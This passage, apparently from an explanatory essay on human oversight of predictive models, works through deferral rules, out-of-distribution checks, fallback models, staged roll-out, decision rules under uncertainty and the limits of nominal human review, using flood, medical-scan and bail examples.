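Such gains are not typical. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did significantly worse than the better of the two working alone. According to MIT Sloan, combinations were most likely to succeed on tasks where people outperformed the AI. Models have improved a great deal since those experiments, so there are probably fewer such tasks now.

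### Letting the model decline a case

Instead of waiting for a person to step in, engineers can have the model pass some cases to one, which researchers call abstention or deferral. Let q be the chance that the model is wrong about a case, h the chance that a human expert is wrong, C the cost of a wrong decision and r the cost of the expert's time. The model should decline the case if

$$qC > r + hC \quad\Rightarrow\quad q > h + \frac{r}{C}$$

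Suppose a wrong reading of a medical scan costs $500 on average, and a specialist charges $30 per scan and is wrong 4% of the time. Using the specialist costs an average of $30 + 0.04 × $500 = $50 per scan, so a scan should go to the specialist if the model has more than a 10% chance ($50 / $500) of misreading it.

| Model's chance of error | Expected cost of using the model | Expected cost of the specialist | Better choice |
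|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $10 | $50 | Model |
| 8% | $40 | $50 | Model |
| 25% | $125 | $50 | Specialist |

The specialist may also find the last scan difficult. If her chance of error on it is 20%, the expected cost of sending it to her is $130, and the hospital should use the model instead. Some systems therefore learn to estimate both the model's and the specialist's chances of error before deciding which should handle a case.

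The rule works only if the estimate of q is good, and the estimate may be far too low on unfamiliar cases. Suppose a model learned from cases in which an input x ranged from 6 to 14, and that its log odds for "disease" are 0.5(x − 10). At x = 14 it gives an 88% chance of disease. At x = 30, far outside its data, it gives 99.995%. A rule based on the model's confidence would accept the prediction at x = 30 first, though it has the least evidence behind it.

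Engineers can add a check that uses only the inputs. For example, the system could measure how far each new case lies from the nearest training cases and decline any that is further away than 99% of held-back cases were. This check would catch x = 30, but it would also decline about 1% of ordinary cases.

A check for unfamiliar inputs would miss a case with ordinary inputs whose meaning has changed. In April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. According to CSET, news-rating programs apparently treated the post as reliable, which led to trades that cut the value of the Dow Jones index by $136 billion for about three minutes. The post would have passed any such check because it came from a trusted news agency. The warning sign was that no other reliable source had reported the explosions. The check would also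 miss Meehl's broken leg, because the formula's inputs are the same whether or not the man's leg is broken.

### Fallback models and limits on exposure

If a system declines a case and no expert is available, it needs a fallback, such as a physical or simple model run alongside the learned one. Some researchers recommend this for record-breaking weather. Suppose a town's learned flood model and its hydraulic model usually agree to within 0.3 metres. If the learned model forecasts a river level of 3.1 metres and the hydraulic model forecasts 5.4 metres, the gap is a warning, and the town can prepare for the higher level until someone finds the cause. Agreement between the models is weaker evidence, because two models tuned to the same records can make the same mistake.

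Sometimes a single physical limit is enough to reject a forecast. The learned flood model described earlier predicted so little runoff that the soil would have had to absorb more rain than it could hold. A program that compares rainfall, runoff and soil capacity could reject such a forecast without making its own. A fallback that predicts the same outcome as last time is useful after a lasting shift, but it can't warn of a flood.

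An organisation can also limit its losses in case every safeguard misses the model's error. Suppose a company that buys and resells houses makes $5,000 on each if its model values them correctly, but there is a 5% chance that the model is overvaluing all of them, in which case the company loses $30,000 on each. The expected profit is $3,250 per house, so a company that considered only expected profit would buy as many as possible. If it has $60 million in reserve, holding 2,000 houses could ruin it. A limit of 1,000 keeps the worst loss to $30 million. To set the limit, the company needs a rough estimate of how large the error could be, but it doesn't need to know whether the 5% is right.

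Staged roll-out puts this kind of limit on a new model. If a fault harms one person in 1,000, a trial of 3,000 decisions has a 95% chance of including at least one case. The trial would harm about three people on average, compared with about 100 if the company used the model for 100,000 decisions at once. But the trial will reveal the fault only if the harm shows up quickly and the trial resembles later use. A trial in spring can't test a flood model on winter storms. A small trial can also miss harm that occurs only when many people use the model. A navigation app that sends 1% of drivers down a short cut won't cause the traffic jam it would cause by sending everyone.

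### Choosing without trusted probabilities

A town council has to decide on flood defences for the next ten years. The table gives the cost of each option in millions of dollars, including construction and damage. The expected cost assumes an 80% chance of no flood, 15% of a moderate flood and 5% of an extreme one.

| Option | No flood | Moderate flood | Extreme flood | Expected cost | Worst case | Largest regret |
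|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No barrier | 0 | 30 | 100 | **9.5** | 100 | 60 |
| Low barrier | 10 | 10 | 70 | 13 | 70 | **30** |
| High barrier | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | **40** | 40 |

An option's regret is its cost minus the lowest cost of any option in the same conditions. If a low flood barrier would cost 70 in an extreme flood and a high one would cost 40, the low barrier's regret in that flood is 30. The minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose largest regret, across all the conditions considered, is smallest.

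Each method leads to a different option. Minimising expected cost means building nothing, but this assumes the council trusts its probabilities and cares only about the average cost. If the chance of a moderate flood stays at 15%, the low barrier becomes cheapest once the chance of an extreme flood passes about 14%, and the high barrier once it passes 50%. The 40 flood-free years in the earlier example are consistent with any ten-year chance from zero to just over 50%, so the record can't rule out any of the three options.

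Preparing for the worst case means choosing the high barrier, even if the chance of an extreme flood is one in a million, because the method doesn't use probabilities. It suits decisions where recovery from the worst outcome would be impossible and protection is affordable.

Minimax regret selects the low barrier as a compromise, and it also requires no probabilities. Its weakness is that adding an option can change the choice even if that option isn't chosen. Suppose an insurer offers a policy that costs $45 million and pays $125 million after an extreme flood. With the policy, the town's total cost would be $45 million, $75 million or $20 million in the three conditions, and none of the methods would select it. But it lowers the best possible cost in an extreme flood from $40 million to $20 million, which raises the low barrier's largest regret to $50 million. Minimax regret then selects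 the high barrier.

All three methods rely on the council having listed every important condition and cost. If the council overlooks a dam upstream that could burst, or a wetland residents value that the barrier would destroy, none of the calculations will account for it.

### Matching safeguards to failures

People are most useful when they know something that isn't in the data. When a flood closes the supermarket, the baker can hear about it on the radio that morning before the shop has sold any bread. An input check may also detect an unprecedented event, but only if the event changes something the model measures.

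A person can also consider a value that the objective leaves out, such as the welfare of a defendant's small child. Abstention doesn't help here, since the model's estimate of the risk of a missed court date may be correct. Some overrides that researchers count as mistakes may have served such a value. In the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, the law allowed judges to consider only misconduct. But staff at the child-protection hotline had to weigh other things besides risk, so disagreeing with the score didn't necessarily mean they had misjudged the risk.

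We have no reason to expect people to notice a slow change better than a statistical test does. If the shop's average sales fall by half a standard deviation, a randomly chosen day after the fall has lower sales than one before it only about 64% of the time. The baker still sees good days and bad days, while a running total of the deviations keeps growing. People respond most strongly to striking events, as the weaker bail judges did, and a slow change doesn't produce one. The baker regains the advantage if the change has a cause that someone can ask about.

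### Human review in name only

Many laws and company policies require a person to approve a model's decisions. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that this seldom improves decisions, even if reviewers can overrule the model, understand how it works and have other information. It cites evidence that people overrule algorithms in harmful ways, gain little from explanations, and focus more on whatever the algorithm highlights. The claim about explanations now looks too strong, since people in the experiments on lending and demand forecasts made better choices when they were shown the algorithm's reasons or inputs.

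Accurate models leave reviewers little to correct. Suppose a model is wrong in 2% of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer catches half of its errors but wrongly reverses 1% of its correct decisions. She corrects 10 cases and spoils about 10 others, so the number of errors stays about the same. An accurate model may also make reviewers less careful. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* studied 181 recruiters and found that those who worked with lower-quality AI learned to use it better and improved their performance. The more experienced recruiters accounted for this effect.

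Having a person review a model's output can change who gets blamed for a mistake. The economist Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received an algorithm's recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright argues that the recommendation made a mistake less damaging to the judge, who could blame the algorithm if a released defendant committed a crime. The company or agency that runs the algorithm can in turn blame the judge, who made the final decision.

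An organisation can check whether its reviewers improve on the model by recording every override and comparing the result with what would have happened under the model's recommendation. Sometimes the decision makes that impossible to observe. If a defendant is jailed, for example, nobody learns what they would have done if released. In such cases the organisation can compare reviewers who receive similar cases, as Angelova and colleagues did. It could then let the reviewers who improve on the model overrule it freely and limit how often the others can. If no reviewer improves on the model, the organisation should stop presenting the review as a safeguard and name the person responsible for the model's mistakes.
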